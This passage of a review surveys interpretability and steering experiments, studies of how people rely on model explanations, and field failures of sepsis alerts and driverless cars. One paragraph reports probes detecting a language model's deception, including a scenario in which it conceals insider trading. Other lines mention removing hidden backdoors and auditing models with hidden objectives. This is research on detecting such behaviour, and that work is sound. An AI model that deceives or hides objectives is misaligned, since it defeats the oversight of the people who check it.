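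Basu and colleagues then tried four ways to use the models' internal representations to correct the missed hazards. The first was on Steerling-8B, a model designed so that people can inspect and change 33,732 named concepts inside it. The other three were on Qwen. For the second, they trained a sparse autoencoder and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. For the third and fourth, which differed slightly, they calculated the average difference between Qwen's activations for hazards it caught and hazards it missed, then added this difference back at a single layer. The third used activation patching at layer 22, and the fourth used steering at layer 23.

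| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
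| Qwen: steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing Steerling's hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Oddly, the best hazard-concept setting switched the concepts off instead of on, which suggests that any disturbance would have changed some answers. Nearly all the concepts had activations close to zero, so they contributed little to the model's output.

Steering Qwen at strength 10 was the most successful method. It corrected 24 percent of the missed hazards and lost 6 percent of the correct detections, raising the total caught from 65 to 80 out of 144. This is probably more than chance, because at strength 5 steering gained ten cases overall while a random direction lost six. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

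It is less clear whether the steered model would be safer to use. Basu and colleagues do not report how steering affected the 256 harmless messages, 40 of which had raised false alarms in the unsteered model. A direction that made urgent advice more likely for every message would also correct missed hazards. They also tested the direction on the same cases they used to calculate it, so it might do worse on new ones.

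Improving the program that scored the model's replies changed the measured detection rate more than any of the steering did. Qwen often gave its advice in the third person, telling the care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor, and the original program, which searched for phrases, missed this. With the improved program, the unsteered model's detection rate was 73 percent instead of 45. The model still missed 39 hazards, but this left about half as many for steering to correct as there had first appeared to be.

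The negative result for the autoencoder is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. No autoencoder existed for this model, so Basu and colleagues trained their own on about 63,000 tokens from the 400 cases. On average, 9 percent of its features (1,455 of 16,384) were active at once, whereas Kim and colleagues give less than 1 percent as typical. The features were therefore probably not the separate concepts the method is supposed to find. Basu and colleagues think later layers may have compensated for the change, but a result of exactly zero in every condition could also mean the change was too small to matter.

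Other researchers have had more success at correcting models. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a network that, like Steerling but on a much smaller scale, first estimates concepts. It uses clinical concepts to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and its performance improved significantly when experts intervened. The concepts did determine this network's answer, but experts had to choose and label them for this one task, and such concepts often do not work for another.

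*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) collects further cases, several of which changed the training data instead of the activations. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. Researchers have used them to find mislabelled examples, the fault that saliency maps could not reveal. One robotics project used them to identify harmful demonstrations, and the robot then achieved record results with a third of the original data.

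Orgad and colleagues also describe AxBench, which compares ways to control language models. Rewriting the prompt or training the model further often worked better than steering with interpretability tools. They call successful examples a small fraction of the literature and want researchers to compare every proposed correction with these simpler methods. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model's answers unchanged and using the probe separately to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. This would avoid the damage that steering causes, but it requires a probe that works on cases unlike those in its training data.

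### Probes and features on unfamiliar data

A probe is itself a learned model, so distribution shift can affect it. In 2023, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined probes that earlier researchers had trained to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes did well on statements like those in their training data but failed on simple negations of them. They had evidently learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in the training sentences.

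Later probes have done better on larger models. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained probes on simple pairs of honest and dishonest statements from Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes in more realistic situations, including one in which the model conceals insider trading. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary chats, the probe caught at least 95 percent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a defence, partly because a probe may also respond to text about deception when the model itself is not being deceptive.

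In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders make probes more reliable. If each autoencoder feature stands for one idea, a probe built from a few relevant features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The team trained probes to recognise harmful requests. An ordinary probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not seen. A probe limited to about twenty autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. These results contributed to the team's decision to give autoencoders lower priority.

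The result concerns a task for which people already had labels, where an ordinary probe is a strong competitor. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for cannot train a probe, and the features that Marks and colleagues found were useful in that situation. AuditBench suggests that this advantage exists for some models but depends heavily on how developers trained them.

Several studies help explain why features may not carry over. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues with autoencoders for a single model, a feature for refusing requests appeared in chats but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Kim and colleagues describe features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, for which a different feature is active instead. An engineer who used such a feature as an alarm would miss those exceptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability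 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also lists features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed. This is underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues also found in the 50 image networks they trained.

Even a stable feature can be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them might represent "doctor" or "man", and no example in the data can show which. If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing the masculine form because of the profession, which is a bias, whereas if it represents "man", the model is only recording the person's gender. To tell which, researchers need sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not. Lee and colleagues also report that steering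 is inconsistent, since the same intervention can work on some inputs and fail or do damage on others.

### How robust training affects interpretability

Adversarial training makes image classifiers easier to understand, although it was not designed to. Tsipras and colleagues compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the outlines and distinctive parts of the objects, without any of the processing that other saliency methods add.

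Their artificial problem gives a simple reason for this. Listing the ordinary classifier's 10,000 small weights explains very little, but the robust classifier is easy to understand because it uses a single feature.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that real pictures contain weak but useful patterns that people cannot see. They altered each training picture in CIFAR-10 slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture labelled "ship" might still look like a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures was right about 63 percent of the time on normal test pictures, where guessing would give 10 percent. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real pictures. A faithful explanation of an ordinary network would have to include these patterns, even though no person would recognise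 them.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the networks' internal representations in the same year. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network's activations matched those for a photograph. With a robust network, the result looked like the photograph. With an ordinary network it usually did not, even though the activations matched closely. Two inputs that look completely different to a person can therefore produce nearly the same activations in an ordinary network.

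A more recent explanation of adversarial examples comes from mechanistic interpretability. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have activations, so the directions for different concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. In 2025, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, because an attacker can combine many small changes that all interfere with the same concept. In very small networks, they found that reducing superposition made the networks more robust, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Adversarial training also affected superposition in ResNet-18, a standard image network. If this holds for larger models, reducing superposition would make a network both harder to attack and easier to separate into individual concepts.

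A network with clearer maps may still rely on the wrong features. Adversarial training removes a network's reliance on patterns that small pixel changes can erase, but such changes would not erase the large, bright text marker on an X-ray. In 2022, Mazda Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones and found that the adversarially trained networks relied more on image backgrounds. Adversarial training could thus make a shortcut easier to see while making the network rely on it more, so someone would still have to look at the maps and remove the shortcut.

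Interpretability tools also need to be robust themselves. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2020 that other researchers had found ways to manipulate saliency maps, and Barez and colleagues still list robustness to attack and behaviour on new data among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. Studies of internal representations have also suggested new defences. Orgad and colleagues describe work in which Stephen Casper and colleagues applied adversarial training to a network's activations instead of its inputs, so that the developer doesn't have to guess what an attacker will do to the input. The method removed hidden backdoors and improved robustness to attacks not anticipated during training.

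## Studies of people who work with model explanations

An interpretability tool prevents an accident only if someone acts correctly on what it shows. Once a model is in use, that person is often a doctor or another user deciding one case at a time. To study how well people do this, researchers give them a task along with a model's answers and show some of them an explanation. The researchers then measure overreliance, which is how often people accept wrong answers.

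Better overall accuracy is poor evidence that people are catching the model's mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right 87 percent of the time, people gain 8.7 points by accepting more right answers and lose 1.3 by accepting more wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by 7.4 points even though they catch fewer errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies that reported gains from explanations and found that in every one, the model would have done better alone. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51 percent accuracy unaided and 75 percent with a model's help, but the model alone scored 87 percent.

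### A readable model that overprices apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see its whole formula. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price, which was the same either way.

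The simplest version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This worked well for ordinary apartments, but it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers put an apartment like this at the end of the test to see which participants would give a lower price than the model.

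People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they followed the model no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. On the apartment that the model overpriced, people who saw a formula corrected the model less than people who did not. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.3 in a repeat with lower prices and almost 0.4 in the fourth experiment. For a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people with no model gave better estimates than people with one.

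The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a red notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They marked the price down more than the others did, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the gap to information overload, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from what is odd about the apartment. The effect of the notice fits this account but doesn't prove it. The formula in the fourth experiment had only two features, so people had little to read. Seeing the numbers add up to the predicted price may instead make the price look justified.

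The notice works much like the alarm that Basu and colleagues suggested building from a probe. But the researchers in the experiment already knew which apartments were unusual, and a real system would have to detect unusual cases itself.

### Help from models that are sometimes wrong

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words from the review or a short written argument for an answer to the law school question.

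On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent and the model alone scored 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88 percent. People with a model beat both unaided people and the model alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not add a significant gain on any of them. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes without help.

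Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the model's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with these low-confidence answers, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer after doubting the model's.

The most relevant medical experiment deliberately gave clinicians faulty models. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They diagnosed two patients without a model, then six with a model's prediction, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased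 one. About half the clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, with image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73.0 percent accuracy that clinicians reached without a model. Explanations recovered about 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost with the biased models. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss.

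The explanations did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a coloured patch over a bone shows only which pixels mattered, and the clinician has to work out what rule the model applied to them. Two-thirds of the participants also did not know that patient demographics could systematically bias AI, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Adebayo and colleagues had a similar result with people who were not warned that a model might rely on shortcuts.

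The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only 8 studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and scored 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant.

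Some medical studies have had more encouraging results. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training reading radiology reports. When both the person and the model were initially wrong, seeing the explanation for the model's wrong answer shifted people towards the right one. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit from explained advice. All of the advice in that study was correct, however, so it shows that following correct advice helps but doesn't test whether people would have noticed wrong advice.

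### The cost of checking

Accepting a wrong answer can be a reasonable choice if checking takes a lot of effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of doing a task or checking a model's answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a simple version of this account, checking is worthwhile when

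p × B > c

where p is the chance that the model is wrong, B is the value of catching a mistake and c is the cost of checking. If a model is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path crossed a wall.

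In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes but reduced it on the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide. The estimated effect on the largest mazes was 1.74, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76. If this estimate is in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were between five and six times higher without the path.

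The other studies varied the effort needed to check an explanation and the payment for a correct answer. People accepted wrong exits more often when the path was written as a list of moves ("left, up, right") than when it was drawn on the maze, and about as often as with no explanation. Raising the payment for a correct answer from 1 to 50 cents reduced overreliance. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. They saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be several percent.

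Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a reader who checks the arguments about law school questions has to follow the same logic as one who answers the questions.

A path through a maze is an unusual explanation because anyone can verify the answer by tracing the path to see whether it crosses a wall. A doctor, however, cannot confirm pneumonia by looking at the highlighted part of an X-ray, even if the highlighting accurately shows what the network used. The maze studies are therefore good evidence for giving people answers they can easily check, but weaker evidence for showing them how a model works.

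Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers, so there was no significant overall gain. Participants did best with the designs they liked least and trusted least.

### Explanations that sound right

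Language models usually give reasons with their answers. These are arguments for the answer and may not describe how the model reached it, so a fluent argument for a wrong answer can look as good as one for a right answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people answers to difficult yes-or-no and two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

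| People who agreed with the answer | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both correct and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Averaged over correct and wrong answers, people were right 44.5 percent of the time with the answer alone, 47.7 percent with explanations and 52.6 percent with sources. These scores are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

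The participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of correct answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Only 28 percent of people said they would ask a follow-up question after seeing an explanation of a correct answer, compared with 71 percent when they saw the answer alone. People evidently mistook plausibility for correctness and felt less need to check. This is a reason to distrust studies that compare explanations by user satisfaction. One of the stronger studies in the medical imaging review, for example, measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 non-experts.

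Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In its argument about Brazil, the model gave the country's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, not the two-thirds it claimed. A reader can catch this mistake with simple division, so the result also fits the view that reliance depends on how much effort checking takes. But only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, and people opened the sources in fewer than 30 percent of cases.

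### Learning from feedback

Many of these experiments never told participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this mattered by reanalysing 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. The meta-analysis had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

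Berger and colleagues found that when people had explanations but no feedback, the joint performance was 0.31 standard deviations worse than that of the better partner (95 percent interval 0.48 to 0.11 worse). When people had both, it was 0.30 better, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none randomly assigned people to receive it or not. Bansal and colleagues told their participants after every question whether they were right. Participants working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but they did equally well without explanations. Good joint performance in a study with explanations therefore doesn't show that the explanations caused it.

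Berger and colleagues also cite Jessica Hullman and colleagues, who argue that some experiments give participants too little information to identify the right answer, even if they reason perfectly. Accepting a wrong answer in such an experiment is not necessarily a sign of bias. This is a fair objection to part of Kim and colleagues' experiment, because people who saw neither an explanation nor sources could only guess whether to believe a surprising answer.

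### Developers and auditors

Seeing the formula made users of the apartment model worse at correcting its mistakes, but it helped the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed the large weight on bathrooms and used it to design apartments that the model would overprice. They write that this would have been harder with a model they could not read. Developers can look for the kinds of cases a model gets wrong, as the pneumonia researchers did, whereas users must judge the single case in front of them.

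This model was small and the people using it knew it well, and controlled studies of professional developers and auditors are scarce. Bansal and colleagues mention research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when considering them for deployment, but that research relied on self-reported trust. The audits of language models with hidden objectives involved only four human teams, and AuditBench used an AI agent as the auditor. There is therefore much less evidence about how well people find faults before a model's release than about how they use its answers afterwards.

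### Months of use and rare errors

According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study consists of one session with about 30 cases and no practice. Models in these experiments also make many mistakes. Half of the models' answers were wrong in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), where a wrong judgement cost participants 25 cents. A model that people use for months may be wrong far less often, and its mistakes may have far more serious consequences.

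If a model makes a serious error once in a thousand cases, a participant who sees 30 cases has only a 3 percent chance of seeing one, so a researcher would need a very large or very long experiment to learn how people respond. The formula for when checking is worth the effort suggests that people would check less. If the chance of an error falls from one in five to one in a thousand, a mistake has to matter 200 times as much to justify the same effort. The user also may not know the error rate.

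Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence would justify. They hypothesize, without presenting new data, that every satisfactory use can increase reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Feedback might not solve the problem, because it would mostly confirm that the model was right. In three studies with records of individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people who received informative signals learned to follow the AI more when it performed better than they did.

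## Field records from hospitals and self-driving cars

Experiments with users usually last a single session, but hospitals and taxi companies have run learned models for years. Their records contain failures that no researcher planted, and for each one we can ask whether a more robust model, or a better understanding of the model, would have prevented it.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

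Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic's fact sheet had listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed*. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, although it raised alerts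 for 18 percent of all patients.

That is nearly 7,000 stays with alerts, of which about one in eight involved sepsis. In many of those, doctors had already started treatment. Only about 180 patients, 7 percent of those with sepsis, had an alert but did not get timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from disagreement over what the model should predict. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but calls that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and ignored scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

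The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so this input can improve a model's test score without giving the doctor new information. Like the asthma rule, the input reflects what doctors did as well as how sick the patients were.

This first version was a regression with fixed weights, which people can read directly. Someone who saw antibiotics on its list of inputs could have suspected the problem without any special tool. But readability makes a model safer only if someone with the right knowledge examines it, and hospitals often install such products without testing them on their own patients.

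### What the second version changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a boosted-tree model, which nobody can read directly, trained to predict a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also adjust it using data from their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The researchers ran the old version in the background for comparison. The new version did better at every site, and the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers also found the alert threshold at each site that would catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases.

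| Health system | AUC of new version | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught with its own threshold of 14. The model did worst at the two sites that were each a single specialist hospital. Patients there have more complicated conditions, and more of them develop sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than an infection they arrive with.

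The last column shows cases for which the model had no usable score in time. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has not had a blood count, because those scores are unreliable. Withholding them is reasonable, but at Michigan it removed nearly a third of the sepsis cases, so the AUCs make the model look more protective than it was.

False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

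Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the type of model and the local adjustment at the same time, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. It does show that a less readable model can work better in practice. The local adjustment reduces the difference between training and use instead of making the model withstand it, so it is not robustness in the strict sense. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

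Doctors' decisions can also affect how accurate a medical model appears after its release. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which would make the alert look correct, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a missed case. The share of patients counted as having sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, which suggests that the first effect was small. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not test whether the model reduced deaths.

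### Two accidents with driverless cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 45 miles per hour, and could have stopped in about 30 metres.

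The software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then alternately as an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking. It had also programmed the car not to brake at full force if that could no longer prevent the crash, and had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator, who was supposed to take over in such situations, had been looking at a phone and began to steer only an instant before the impact.

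The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and weak safety culture among the contributing factors.

A model that recognised Herzberg reliably would probably have prevented her death, so this was partly a failure of robustness. But ordinary code discarded her earlier positions and delayed the braking. Engineers could read that code without interpretability tools and could have fixed it without improving the classifier. Uber later changed both behaviours. When it ran the revised software on the recorded data, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

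The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired for the investigation Cruise commissioned, reconstructed the event from the car's data. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed it to pull over after such a collision. One camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her.

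In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that this fault could lead to a serious injury once in every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver. By the 3/n rule, a perfect record over that distance would rule out only faults that occur more often than about once in 1.7 million miles, so the company could not have relied on road testing to find this one.

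Better perception under the car would have helped here too, and so would an engineer asking in advance what the pull-over rule would do with a person trapped there. Cruise made a simpler fix, changing the software so that the car stays where it is after certain collisions.

### Unusual conditions on Waymo's roads

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests had come in faster than its staff could answer.

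The cars could evidently handle a dark signal, but the arrangement for handing difficult cases to people failed because it had enough staff only if few cars needed help at once. A citywide change in conditions violates that assumption. It also violates the 3/n rule's assumption that trials are independent, since a thousand cars with the same software can all have the same problem on the same evening.

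Waymo's trouble with school buses has lasted longer. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, began investigating after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the cars slowed or stopped, then passed the bus.

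Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall the next month. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding of fault, that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public, and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Because Waymo's fleet was also growing, the incident rate may have fallen after the update, but the update did not eliminate the problem.

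It is unknown whether the update fixed only particular situations, as retraining did for the Go programs. NHTSA's inquiry is supposed to determine the causes. Understanding the model would help here, because engineers who know why a car passes a stopped bus can judge whether an update covers the other situations where the car might do the same.

Closed freeway lanes caused a third problem. Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from state freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited three cars that had entered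 construction zones and one that had tried to get past a police car slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

Waymo then issued two recalls on the same day. One was for cars entering closed lanes, which Hale (2026) reports happened 11 times in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo had no final software fix for this problem, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other recall was for cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

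### Restricting where a model operates

Keeping self-driving cars off freeways makes them safer without making the model more robust or easier to understand. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may operate. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the usual argument that a system is safe depends on it operating in conditions similar to those its designers considered.

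The same report describes a drone that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions beat it easily. Someone who only needs to win on the original track can ignore this weakness, and a taxi company can similarly choose routes where its model already works well.

A restriction takes effect at once and doesn't require knowing why the model fails, but it works only if someone can define the conditions to avoid and detect them in time. Freeways appear on every map, so a company can exclude them within hours. A stopped school bus or a police officer waving traffic through can turn up on almost any street, so the cars have to handle them correctly or recognise them and ask for help.

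### Waymo's crash rates

Despite these problems, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crashes per million miles alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same places. The last two columns convert the published differences into approximate numbers of crashes.

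| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's total | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

Because there were only three serious crashes, the expected number over this distance is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 crashes would be about 85 percent fewer than expected at the human rate, if that rate is correct.

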